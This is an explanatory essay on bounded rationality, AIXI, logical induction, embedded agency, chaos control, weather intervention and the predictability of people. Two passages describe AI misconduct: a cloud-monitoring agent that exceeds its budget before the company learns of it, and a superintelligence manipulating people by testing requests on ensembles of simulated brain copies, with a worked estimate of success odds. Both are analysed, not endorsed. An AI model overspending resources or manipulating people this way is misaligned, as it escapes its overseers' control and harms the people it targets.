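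Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads postcodes and must finish with each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quick method takes 2 seconds and reads 60% of postcodes correctly, while a slow one takes 6 seconds and reads 90%. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first ten seconds. The quick method alone sorts 48% of letters correctly, and the slow one 36%. Running the quick method and then the slow one sorts 54%. In their simulation, with 40 methods to choose from, the best sequence beat the best single method by about 7% at the most productive letter rate, on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly.

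They also show that a program can do well without knowing its deadline in advance. It runs a solution designed for a one-second deadline, then one for two seconds, then four, and so on. Suppose the best program for a nine-second deadline uses all nine seconds. The rounds for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds take 31 seconds, and the last gives an answer at least as good as that program's. A machine four times as fast finishes them all in under eight seconds. In this setting, a fourfold increase in speed is therefore enough to make up for not knowing the deadline. If an answer steadily loses value as time passes and the program gets no signal of the deadline, it also needs an aspiration level to determine when to stop, much as in Simon's proposal.

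Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that their agents are very simple and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for more complex ones. The regress also applies to designers, who have limited computing power too. Finding the best sequence of postcode readers is a short calculation, but nobody knows the best chess program that fits in 8 megabytes. A designer can learn the methods from experience and accept a small loss. If each learned method is within ε of the best for its running time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the true value, the program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2δ.

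### AIXI, an agent with unlimited computation

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, which has no limit on computation at all. AIXI considers every environment whose behaviour, or probabilities, a computer program could generate. It gives an environment ν a prior weight of

2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in binary digits of the shortest program for ν. A world that needs ten more digits gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule after each observation and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

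If the real world is computable, it is among AIXI's hypotheses, so the realizability assumption holds. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the results of following its own policy. But no computer can run AIXI, because its calculations cover infinitely many programs and no general method can find the shortest one for a given environment. Researchers use it as a standard for judging agents that can be built.

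The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters in the long run for an agent that only makes predictions. A program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so switching languages changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of language can matter enormously for an agent that acts.

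Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, however poor, this prior gives a high weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. As long as the agent obeys, this world produces the same observations as a normal one, so the agent never sees evidence against it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent assigns the punishing world a probability of 1/(1 + ε), which is about 91% when ε is 0.1. Any deviation then has an expected value of at most about 0.09, so the agent will not deviate while it expects more than 0.1 from the policy. An AIXI agent with such a prior could go on predicting only a third of a sequence of binary digits correctly, although random guesses would get half of them right.

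Other priors cause different failures. If AIXI cares only about a fixed number of steps, one prior makes all actions look equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives another, the Gödel prior, which prevents a variant called AIXItl from taking any action.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in this sense, because for any policy there is a computable environment that gives it high reward and other policies low reward. AIXI also earns the highest average reward across environments when they are weighted by its own prior. With different weights, AIXI may come close to the lowest possible average, while a policy of doing nothing may come close to the highest.

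These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the languages behind them unnatural. Their proofs do not show that AIXI would fail with an ordinary programming language. But nobody has defined "natural" in a way that would rule out the bad cases. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily different machines can simulate each other, but found that the probability distribution this required does not exist.

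The agent could also explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. This can reveal that a feared punishment does not exist. But Leike and Hutter warn that one exploring agent with a proven performance guarantee has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The agent would meet the guarantee even if it fell into a trap it could never leave, as long as it then did as well as possible there. In some environments where every mistake is reversible, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead learns to act optimally without extra exploration.

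### Uncertainty about the result of a calculation

The dam operator gave each possible result of the finer simulation a probability of 50%, although the readings and the program already determined the result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty. An agent can reduce it by thinking, without observing anything new. The paper's example is someone who knows how to calculate π but has not worked out its 87,653rd digit.

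Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about provable mathematical statements. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Every provable mathematical statement follows logically from "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of each one as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner would already know what a simulation would show and would have no reason to run it.

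Garrabrant and colleagues replace perfect consistency with a weaker requirement, which they define using a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process publishes proofs. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible losses would stop growing once the proof appeared, and it would gain 50 cents on every share after that. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a strategy computable in polynomial time can exploit its prices.

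"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Each day the inductor simulates a growing collection of traders, limits each one's losses, and combines their orders into a single order. On day n, it searches for prices at which this combined order can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain never reaches $1. Suitable prices always exist because the traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. They exist even for a statement such as "This statement is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents", because a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

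A logical inductor can learn patterns in the outputs of programs long before it can compute those outputs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and each run takes much longer than the last. The inductor eventually becomes nearly certain on day n that the nth output will be 0, 1 or 2, even if that run needs another million years to finish. If it finds no usable pattern in the distant digits of π, it gives each digit a probability of about 10%.

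However, these guarantees apply only in the long run, and there is no general way to calculate how long that is. Suppose a formula gave a date by which the price of any provable statement would have risen above 99%, and similar dates for every higher level short of 100%. Anyone could then test a statement by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was still too low on one of these dates. For an unprovable statement, the price stays below some level short of 100%, so the check would eventually find such a date. This would be a method for deciding whether any statement is provable, and no such method exists. A logical inductor could also give arbitrary answers for its first million days and still meet the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and point out that it does not select which questions to work on, so the operator could not use it to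 decide whether to run the simulation.

### An agent inside its own world

AIXI is separate from its environment. It sends actions and receives observations, but nothing in the environment can damage or change it. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world. If the dam operator's computer is in the valley, for example, a bad release could flood it. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of its environment.

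An agent's model has to fit inside the world it describes. Suppose a world consists of 101 switches, and the agent's memory is 100 of them. The world has 2¹⁰¹ possible states and the memory only 2¹⁰⁰, so the memory cannot hold a separate record for every state. The agent might still describe an orderly world in full, since a short program can generate a large pattern and can even contain a description of itself. But to forecast such a world in every detail, the agent would have to simulate its own simulation and finish before the events happened. If an agent always did the opposite of what it predicted it would do, it could never predict itself correctly, however fast its computer was.

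Embedded agents therefore have to leave something out of their models of the world, so realizability usually fails. More computing power does not necessarily help, because a larger computer is also a larger part of the world to model. Realizability can also fail for AIXI if it meets a second AIXI. AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI can fall outside the set it considers.

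Choosing an action is also harder for an embedded agent. AIXI can treat the world as a function, put in each action and compare the results, but an embedded agent's choice is a result of its own program, which is part of the world. Suppose an agent proves from its own code that it won't release the water. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false assumption, so "if I release the water, the town floods" and "if I release the water, the town stays dry" are both true. The agent needs another way to work out what would happen if it acted differently. In the long run, a logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, but these don't give it a rule for choosing.

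### Spending a budget on thinking

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that AI agents built on language models constantly decide how much computation, money and human attention to spend on deciding what to do. In one of his examples, an agent monitors a company's cloud servers. When it notices a fault, it may start more servers and run paid diagnostic tools, and the company may learn the cost only after the agent has exceeded its budget.

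An operating system typically sets a fixed limit on resource use and stops a program that exceeds it. Foster argues that agents need budgets they can reason about, so that they devote more resources to valuable goals and switch to simpler methods as the budget runs low. He also wants software that predicts how much of the budget an action will use and can block the action in advance. He thinks people should judge an agent's decision by the information, time and resources it had when it decided. His paper is a research agenda and does not test these ideas.

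The results in this section give more specific guidance for narrow, repeated tasks. A builder can measure how long each method takes and how good its answers are, then design the agent to find a usable answer quickly and double its effort in each further round. The agent should run another calculation only if the result could change what it does. These measurements are useful as long as future tasks resemble past ones.

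Bounded optimality defines the best program for an agent's hardware, but the definition requires a probability for each environment. A postal service can estimate these probabilities by counting letters. The designers of a superintelligence meant for every kind of task would not have such measurements for most of what it met. If an agent might meet any environment, the probabilities amount to a universal prior like AIXI's, and Leike and Hutter's results show how much can depend on the choice of prior.

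## Can an agent control what it cannot predict?

Heninger argued from his pinball calculation that nobody can predict the ball for more than about 12 bounces, and that players therefore can't plan a strategy that works consistently. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the conclusion about strategy does not follow, because the calculation includes a ball and three disks but no player. He says expert players can go for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly because they are tired.

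Heninger writes in his post that the best pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They score mostly on the parts of the table where the ball moves predictably, which he admits makes for "a pretty boring game". He thought this supported his view because even the best players have to avoid the disks, but Branwen thought it refuted that view because players can still score almost without limit.

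The calculation does limit one task, launching the ball among the disks and keeping it there without touching it again. It limits the score only if the game has no other way to score.

Even among the disks, a player who could steer the ball would do far better. Suppose errors grow fivefold with each bounce, as Heninger calculated. If a camera measures the ball's path to within 0.1 millimetres before every bounce, and a magnet under the board corrects its course afterwards, the ball reaches the next disk within 0.5 millimetres of its target, even after a thousand bounces. The magnet never has to move the ball by more than 3 millimetres.

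Engineers call this feedback control, which means steering a system by measuring it repeatedly and correcting small deviations.

### Control of chaos

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to steer a chaotic system with very small corrections. Such a system typically has infinitely many repeating patterns that it would follow forever if nothing disturbed it, but they are unstable, so the system passes close to them and soon moves away. The controller picks a useful pattern, waits until the system comes near it, and then keeps the system there by slightly adjusting one of the system's settings.

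Take the insect population again, but suppose that next year's population is now rx(1 − x), with r normally at 3.9. A keeper can change r a little each year by altering the food supply. A population of 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744, would reproduce itself exactly. If the population is off by a small amount d, and the keeper changes r by Δr, next year's deviation is approximately

−1.9d + 0.19Δr.

Without the keeper, the deviation nearly doubles each year and changes sign. If the keeper sets Δr to about 10d, the two terms cancel. If r can move by at most 0.05, the keeper can cancel any deviation of up to 0.005. Starting from the largest such deviation, the population is within about 0.0002 of the target after one year and within a millionth after two.

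The keeper can only wait until the population comes that close by chance, which would probably take around a hundred years. Halving the permitted change in r would roughly double the wait. Ott and colleagues derived a similar rule for systems with two variables and confirmed it in simulations. They also found that random disturbances can occasionally knock the system out of the controlled pattern, and the controller then has to wait again.

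The keeper can control the population without knowing the equation. Ott and colleagues explain how to estimate the pattern and the right correction from past measurements alone, and the estimate can be rough. In this example, any correction between about 5 and 15 times the deviation brings the population back, though some take longer. In the fish pond, a model error of at most 0.005 ruined an eight-week forecast. A rough estimate is enough for the keeper because the keeper measures the effect of each error a year later and corrects it.

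Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage. The same keeper could choose a two-year cycle, with populations of 0.359 and 0.897, and switch back later. In a system that had settled into one stable pattern, such small adjustments would only shift that pattern slightly. But the keeper can only choose among patterns that the system nearly follows anyway. With r between 3.85 and 3.95, the only possible constant populations are between 0.740 and 0.747. To hold the population at 0.5, the keeper would have to reduce r to 2.

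Later in 1990, physicists used the method on a real system, a vibrating metal ribbon. They held it in each of two patterns and switched between them at will.

### How much must the controller measure?

If the keeper's count is wrong by up to 0.001, the correction is slightly wrong too, and next year's deviation can be as large as 0.0019. It never gets larger, because the keeper counts again each year. A forecaster who counted once with the same accuracy could predict the uncontrolled population to within 0.1 for only about nine years. The keeper can maintain control indefinitely, but must count often enough to correct deviations before chaos makes them too large.

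The data-rate theorem gives that minimum for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Suppose the keeper knows only that the deviation lies somewhere in a range of width w. A year later, the range is 1.9w wide. One bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can tell the keeper which half of the range contains the population, which reduces the width to 0.95w. One bit a year is therefore enough. If deviations grew by a factor of 2.1, the range would widen by 5% every year despite the answer, and the keeper would eventually lose control. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the general condition as

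R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where R is the number of bits per step and the sum covers every independent direction in which deviations grow, each by a factor λᵢ per step. For the keeper, it is log₂ 1.9, or 0.93 bits a year. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each unstable direction makes its own demand on the link between sensor and controller.

These rates can be surprisingly low. If errors in a system doubled daily in each of a thousand directions, controlling it would need just over a thousand bits a day, which any telephone line could carry. Finding the right bits is harder, because the sensors have to measure the system along the directions in which errors grow.

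The theorem shows that the difficulty of predicting a system is related to the difficulty of controlling it, since the growth rate that shortens a forecast also raises the rate at which a controller needs information. Some of Heninger's critics therefore went too far when they said the two were unrelated. But a forecaster needs all the information at the start, while a controller can collect it along the way.

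Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit that is not restricted to linear systems. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the state. Let ΔH be the reduction in entropy from one action. Then

ΔH with measurement ≤ ΔH without measurement + I,

where I is the number of bits the controller has learned about the state. Each bit of measurement therefore improves control by at most one bit. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* specifies that the middle term is the most that action without measurement could achieve from any initial spread of states.

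Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, the odds stay even. If it looks first, it can ensure the switch ends up off, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. A controller that could set the switch to "off" from either position would not need to look. Branwen gives a more surprising example of control without measurement, a pendulum that can stand upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

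*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extended this approach to complex chaotic systems and applied it to reducing drag in a turbulent flow along a wall.

How much information a controller needs also depends on its goal. With r at 3.9, a population between 0.095 and 0.975 stays in that range without intervention, so a keeper who only wants to prevent extinction does not need to count it. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, proves that for one class of chaotic systems, the minimum data rate for keeping the system within a set of states is at least its total instability minus the instability that never drives it out of the set. If the set already attracts and holds the system, the controller needs no information. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* also notes that the formula for linear systems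 does not automatically apply to nonlinear ones.

### Where feedback fails

Feedback takes time, and the deviation keeps growing until the correction arrives. Suppose the keeper's count is accurate to 0.0001, and the keeper uses the formula to estimate how far the deviation will have grown by the time the food supply changes. The corrections can then arrive up to four years late, but with a longer delay the deviation may exceed 0.005, the most the keeper can correct. Each tenfold improvement in the count allows about three and a half more years of delay, so the tolerable delay again grows only logarithmically with precision. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) proves that a fixed delay does not increase the number of different messages a controller needs, but it allows corrections of any size.

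Some systems change as fast as a controller can measure them and respond. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts the method of Ott and colleagues for such systems by calculating each correction one or more cycles in advance. This gives the controller more time, but makes it depend on a short forecast.

A controller also needs actuators, meaning devices that can change the system. An astronomer who could measure three black holes perfectly would still have no way to move them. Some plans also allow no correction after the first step. Space agencies give probes small engines so that a slightly wrong launch doesn't ruin the mission, but someone who releases an insect species on an island may have no way to correct a mistake. The prediction horizon fully limits any plan that depends on a long chain of chaotic events that nobody can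 adjust later.

The value of a long-range forecast therefore depends on how easily the agent can change course. Suppose a company must match its capacity to demand, which in two years will be either 80 or 120 units, with equal probability. Each unit of mismatch costs £1 million. The company plans for 100 units and will learn the true demand one month ahead. If it cannot change its capacity that late, it will lose £20 million, all of which a forecast two years ahead would save. If late changes cost £200,000 a unit, it can adjust by 20 units for £4 million, so the early forecast is worth only £4 million.

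In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied a more general model of a decision-maker who keeps adjusting to a changing environment. They found that short-range predictability can matter much more than long-range predictability, even when adjustment is expensive, the decision-maker cares a great deal about the future, and the distant future is very uncertain. Their result covers decisions that people can revise, and a city has less opportunity to revise a sea wall built to last a century.

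### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to keep an extremely hot gas, or plasma, away from its walls. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes it unstable. Without constant correction, the plasma would drift up or down and hit the wall within a fraction of a second.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a simulator and then used it to run a real tokamak in Switzerland. The network adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and at one point kept two separate plasmas in the device.

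Branwen uses fusion as an example of fast control making up for limited intelligence. He argues more generally that speed, the quality of predictions and the strength of interventions can substitute for one another. The insect example supports this within limits, because a keeper with better counts can respond later, and one who can adjust r over a larger range can tolerate worse counts. The Swiss network also had to control only a few large quantities, such as the plasma's position, shape and current. It did not predict or remove the small turbulent eddies, which still carried heat out of the plasma.

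Short forecasts can also help. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to estimate how likely the magnetic field was to tear and reconnect. In experiments at an American tokamak, the controller changed the plasma's heating and shape before the field could tear.

### Steering simulated weather

The atmosphere is much harder to steer. From the early 1960s, American researchers tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) notes that they never reliably confirmed an effect.

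Because weather is chaotic, a tiny push can eventually change a storm, but the agent can't choose how. According to *A duality principle for chaotic systems*, the push's effect becomes large only once it is too far ahead for anyone to predict. If a push and the error in the starting state grow at the same rate, a push smaller than the error makes no predictable difference before the forecast fails.

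Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, controlled a chaotic system by pushing it repeatedly. They used Lorenz's three-equation system, whose path loops around one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular intervals. One simulation represented nature, and the controller had to keep it on one wing using only noisy measurements taken every eight steps.

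After each measurement, the controller ran three forecasts covering the next four loops. If any of them switched wings, it gave the simulated nature a small push at each of the seven steps before the next measurement. It set the direction of the push from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that did not. Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 tests of 8,000 steps each for each size of push.

| Size of each push | Tests in which nature stayed on one wing |
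|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 of 40 |
| 0.05 | 39 of 40 |
| 0.1 | 33 of 40 |
| 0.5 | 21 of 40 |

A push of 0.05 is less than 4% of the typical measurement error, and slightly smaller pushes also worked in a variant that pushed only one variable. But seven pushes of 0.05 in the same direction add up to 0.35, slightly more than the typical error in the controller's estimate of the state (0.32). The largest pushes did worse partly because the controller also pushed in response to false alarms. The controller still needed forecasts, and it rarely succeeded when they covered less than about two and a half loops, roughly the time a switch takes to develop.

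Later work improved the method. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) used information from all the forecast runs instead of just two, which kept the same system on one wing with smaller pushes and shorter forecasts. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, prevented extreme values in a larger toy model of the atmosphere, although the controller could measure only part of it. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) varied the spacing and strength of simulated actuators that act on only one region.

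Sawada and colleagues then tested their controller on a realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, it made a one-hour forecast and removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air where this would weaken the storm most. The best places were about 250 kilometres from the centre. The storm weakened in all of the six experiments except the one with the most restricted interventions. The controller treated less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas the sea-surface cooling in an earlier study had to cover about 100,000.

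However, removing half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air from a layer 500 metres deep and 1,000 square kilometres in area means removing nearly 300,000 tonnes of water, and the controller might target a different place an hour later. The controller also had measurements every ten kilometres, with wind errors of only 0.1 metres per second, and a forecast model with the same equations as the simulated storm. Sawada and colleagues say they aimed to find promising interventions, not to show that cyclones are controllable.

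Japan has a research programme on controlling the weather. In *Moonshot Goal 8*, Japan's Cabinet Office aims to demonstrate realistic interventions on a computer and test them in experiments by 2030, and to significantly reduce damage from typhoons and extreme rain by 2050. Miyoshi, Nakazawa and colleagues (2025), in *The fourth-year overview of Japan's Moonshot Goal 8 R&D program*, report promising simulations of interventions in heavy downpours, but found typhoons hard to influence with any intervention within human capability because typhoons are larger and better organised than downpours.

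One of the programme's projects aims to make rain fall over the sea before it reaches land. *Artificial generation of upstream maritime heavy rains to govern intense-rain-induced disasters* (2026), a report from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), describes a simulation of heavy rain in Kyushu in August 2021. When simulated offshore structures slowed the wind, total rainfall in the target area fell by about 20%. In other simulations, offshore structures reduced the intensity of heavy rain by 5 to 8%. The researchers estimate that suitable conditions occur about four times a year in that part of Japan. According to JST, an intervention must work, need no more energy than people can supply, and be found by a computer before the rain arrives. JST's researchers also made preliminary cloud-seeding flights in the winter of 2025–2026 and found practical problems with coordinating aircraft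 and choosing clouds.

An AI weather model can test interventions much faster than a physics-based model, but an optimiser may exploit the model's errors. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) looks for small changes in wind and temperature that would reduce extreme rain in GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. Direct optimisation removed almost all the rain from the target area, sometimes without affecting neighbouring areas, which is physically unrealistic. Keeping the changes closer to weather patterns the model had learned reduced the rain by less and moved some of it to neighbouring areas. This result is more believable, but anyone using such a method would have to decide which areas get the extra rain.

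### Does a capable agent need a model of everything?

Branwen also argues that a highly effective agent may model only a tiny part of its environment. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, one leading into a completely chaotic world and the other bringing the highest possible reward. The best agent always takes the second action and never learns anything about the chaotic world. Similarly, a target population and a rough correction factor are enough for the insect keeper.

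However, a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to imply that control requires prediction. It shows that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one. Here a model is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

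The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. We could give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most 30 times in 100 presses, or it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely alternative, so its choice shows whether it treats the door as opening on more or less than about 30% of presses. Repeating the test with other numbers narrows the estimate.

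Let n be the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and let δ be its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a door opens half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% and goals of 101 steps must have a model that gives the door's probability of opening to within about 0.07, or 0.007 if the goals have 10,001 steps. The model of the agent with 101-step goals could still omit an event with a probability of 1%, because the permitted error for that event is about 0.015. The theorem requires no model from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

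The theorem is consistent with Branwen's example because his agent has only one goal. If the agent also had to reach particular places in the chaotic world, it would need to know how that world responds to its actions. The theorem does count against the stronger claim that an agent could become good at almost everything without learning how most of its environment works.

The model the theorem describes gives probabilities for the next step, so the theorem also doesn't require an agent to predict chaos far ahead. An agent that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has a perfect model of the coin. The theorem compares the agent with the best possible one, which can't predict how the coin will land either.

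Its strict assumptions are that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. In reality, extinct species do not come back, and much of the world is hidden. Richens and colleagues expect the limits on agents to be even stronger in realistic environments, but they have not proved this. They argue that where nobody can learn an accurate model beforehand, an agent has no guarantee of achieving long sequences of goals. It has to learn as it acts, and can't learn faster than its environment responds.

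## How far can people and economies be predicted and planned?

Nobody has equations for a person's behaviour like those physicists have for a pinball or a plasma, so researchers can find out how predictable people are only by trying to predict them. One of the largest attempts was the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest held in 2017.

### Six outcomes in a child's life

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which used data from a long-running study of thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from when the child was 15. These were the child's grades and perseverance,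 the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been faced with eviction, the main carer had lost a job, or the carer had taken part in job training. The teams had to predict the same six outcomes for other families.

The organisers scored each team by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the real outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average among the families whose outcomes the teams had seen. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. In terms of the typical size of an error, the best team improved on the average by about 11% for grades and by 2.5% for an outcome such as eviction.

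Many teams used complex machine-learning methods, which helped very little. A simple model did almost as well as the best team, and better than many others, with four pieces of information: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. Combining the teams' predictions did not help much either, because the teams mostly made the same mistakes. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth.

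A weak prediction can still be useful. Suppose a school wants to help the tenth of its children who will have the lowest grades, and grades follow a normal distribution. With perfect foresight, it would choose children whose grades would average 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. With an R² of 0.2, the children it chose would average about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. That is much better than picking at random, but the school would still miss many of the children who needed help most.

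### Where the error comes from

Some of the same researchers then went to ask the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

Here X is everything the data include about a child, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the prediction. The first part, irreducible error, arises because children with identical data can have different outcomes. The second part, learning error, arises because the model does not correctly predict the average outcome for those children.

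Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 families, and deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had got badly wrong. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly, after the period the data covered. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. The model predicted that a boy called Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75. He was attending school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out.

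Other causes were already present by age nine, but the survey had not recorded them. An elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. Another girl described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest option, which did not show that the two physically fought and that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

These stories are explanations after the event, so they can't show that Bella would have done well if her father had lived, or how much of the total error comes from each source. The researchers reduced one risk of bias by using a lead interviewer who did not know the child's grades for each interview.

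Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error, because the model would have more possible patterns to choose from. Even if an expert narrowed the 12,942 items to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children.

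A superintelligence could reduce learning error with better background knowledge. It could also remove some of the "irreducible" error by observing far more about each family, because that error is irreducible only for a fixed set of data. But to predict Charles's grades from age nine, it would have to foresee which room he would sit in six years later. A teacher who checked his work every week would notice the problem without any forecast.

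Groups are easier to predict than individuals. If each of 10,000 carers independently has a 20% chance of losing their job, a forecaster can expect about 2,000 job losses, give or take 40, without knowing which carers will be affected. This works only while the causes are independent. In a recession, many people lose their jobs for the same reason, and the size of the group no longer makes the total predictable.

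### Would a copy of the brain do better?

A superintelligence might try to simulate a particular person's brain instead of looking for patterns in surveys. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends Heninger's pinball argument to this case. The Lyapunov time of a chaotic system (1/λ) is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. According to AI Impacts, this time is typically under a second for chaos in networks of neurons, so even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second.

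That figure treats the Lyapunov time as the prediction horizon. By the horizon formula, the horizon is the Lyapunov time multiplied by ln(Δ/δ), where Δ is the tolerable error and δ is the starting error. If Δ/δ is a million, the copy matches for about 7 seconds when the Lyapunov time is half a second, and for about 0.7 seconds when it is a twentieth of a second. Making the starting error another million times smaller only doubles these times, so the conclusion that nobody could predict a chaotic brain's exact activity for long is sound.

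Even if the brain is chaotic, that may not matter for behaviour. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated from recordings in rats that one extra electrical pulse in a single neuron causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to, which supports the view that tiny disturbances spread. But they also concluded that the exact timing of pulses must be mostly noise, and that the brain therefore probably relies on average firing rates. A person's name, habits and opinions stay the same from day to day despite this noise, so they can't depend on the details that chaos changes.

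Chaos in the brain would not by itself stop a superintelligence from manipulating someone by testing messages on simulated copies. AI Impacts argues that this would not work because a copy would not respond exactly as the person would, though it accepts that some of the brain's activity is not chaotic and that some of the chaos may have predictable statistics. But a superintelligence could run an ensemble of slightly different copies, as weather services do with their forecasts. If 700 of 1,000 copies agreed to a request, it could estimate the chance of agreement at 70%, with a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. It could then compare requests and choose the one most likely to succeed.

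Chaos also matters less for making a working copy of a mind than for forecasting what the original will do. After a minute, the copy might make different choices from the original but still behave as the same person could have behaved that day.

The ensemble gives correct probabilities only if the simulation is correct, and errors in the model's structure are a more immediate obstacle than chaos. Scientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but AI Impacts reported in 2023 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. AI Impacts also leaves open the possibility that the probabilities change chaotically as the person's brain changes.

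### How well can anyone forecast world events?

Forecasting tournaments measure how well people predict such things as whether a government will fall by a certain date or how much oil will cost. The people with the best records are called superforecasters. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

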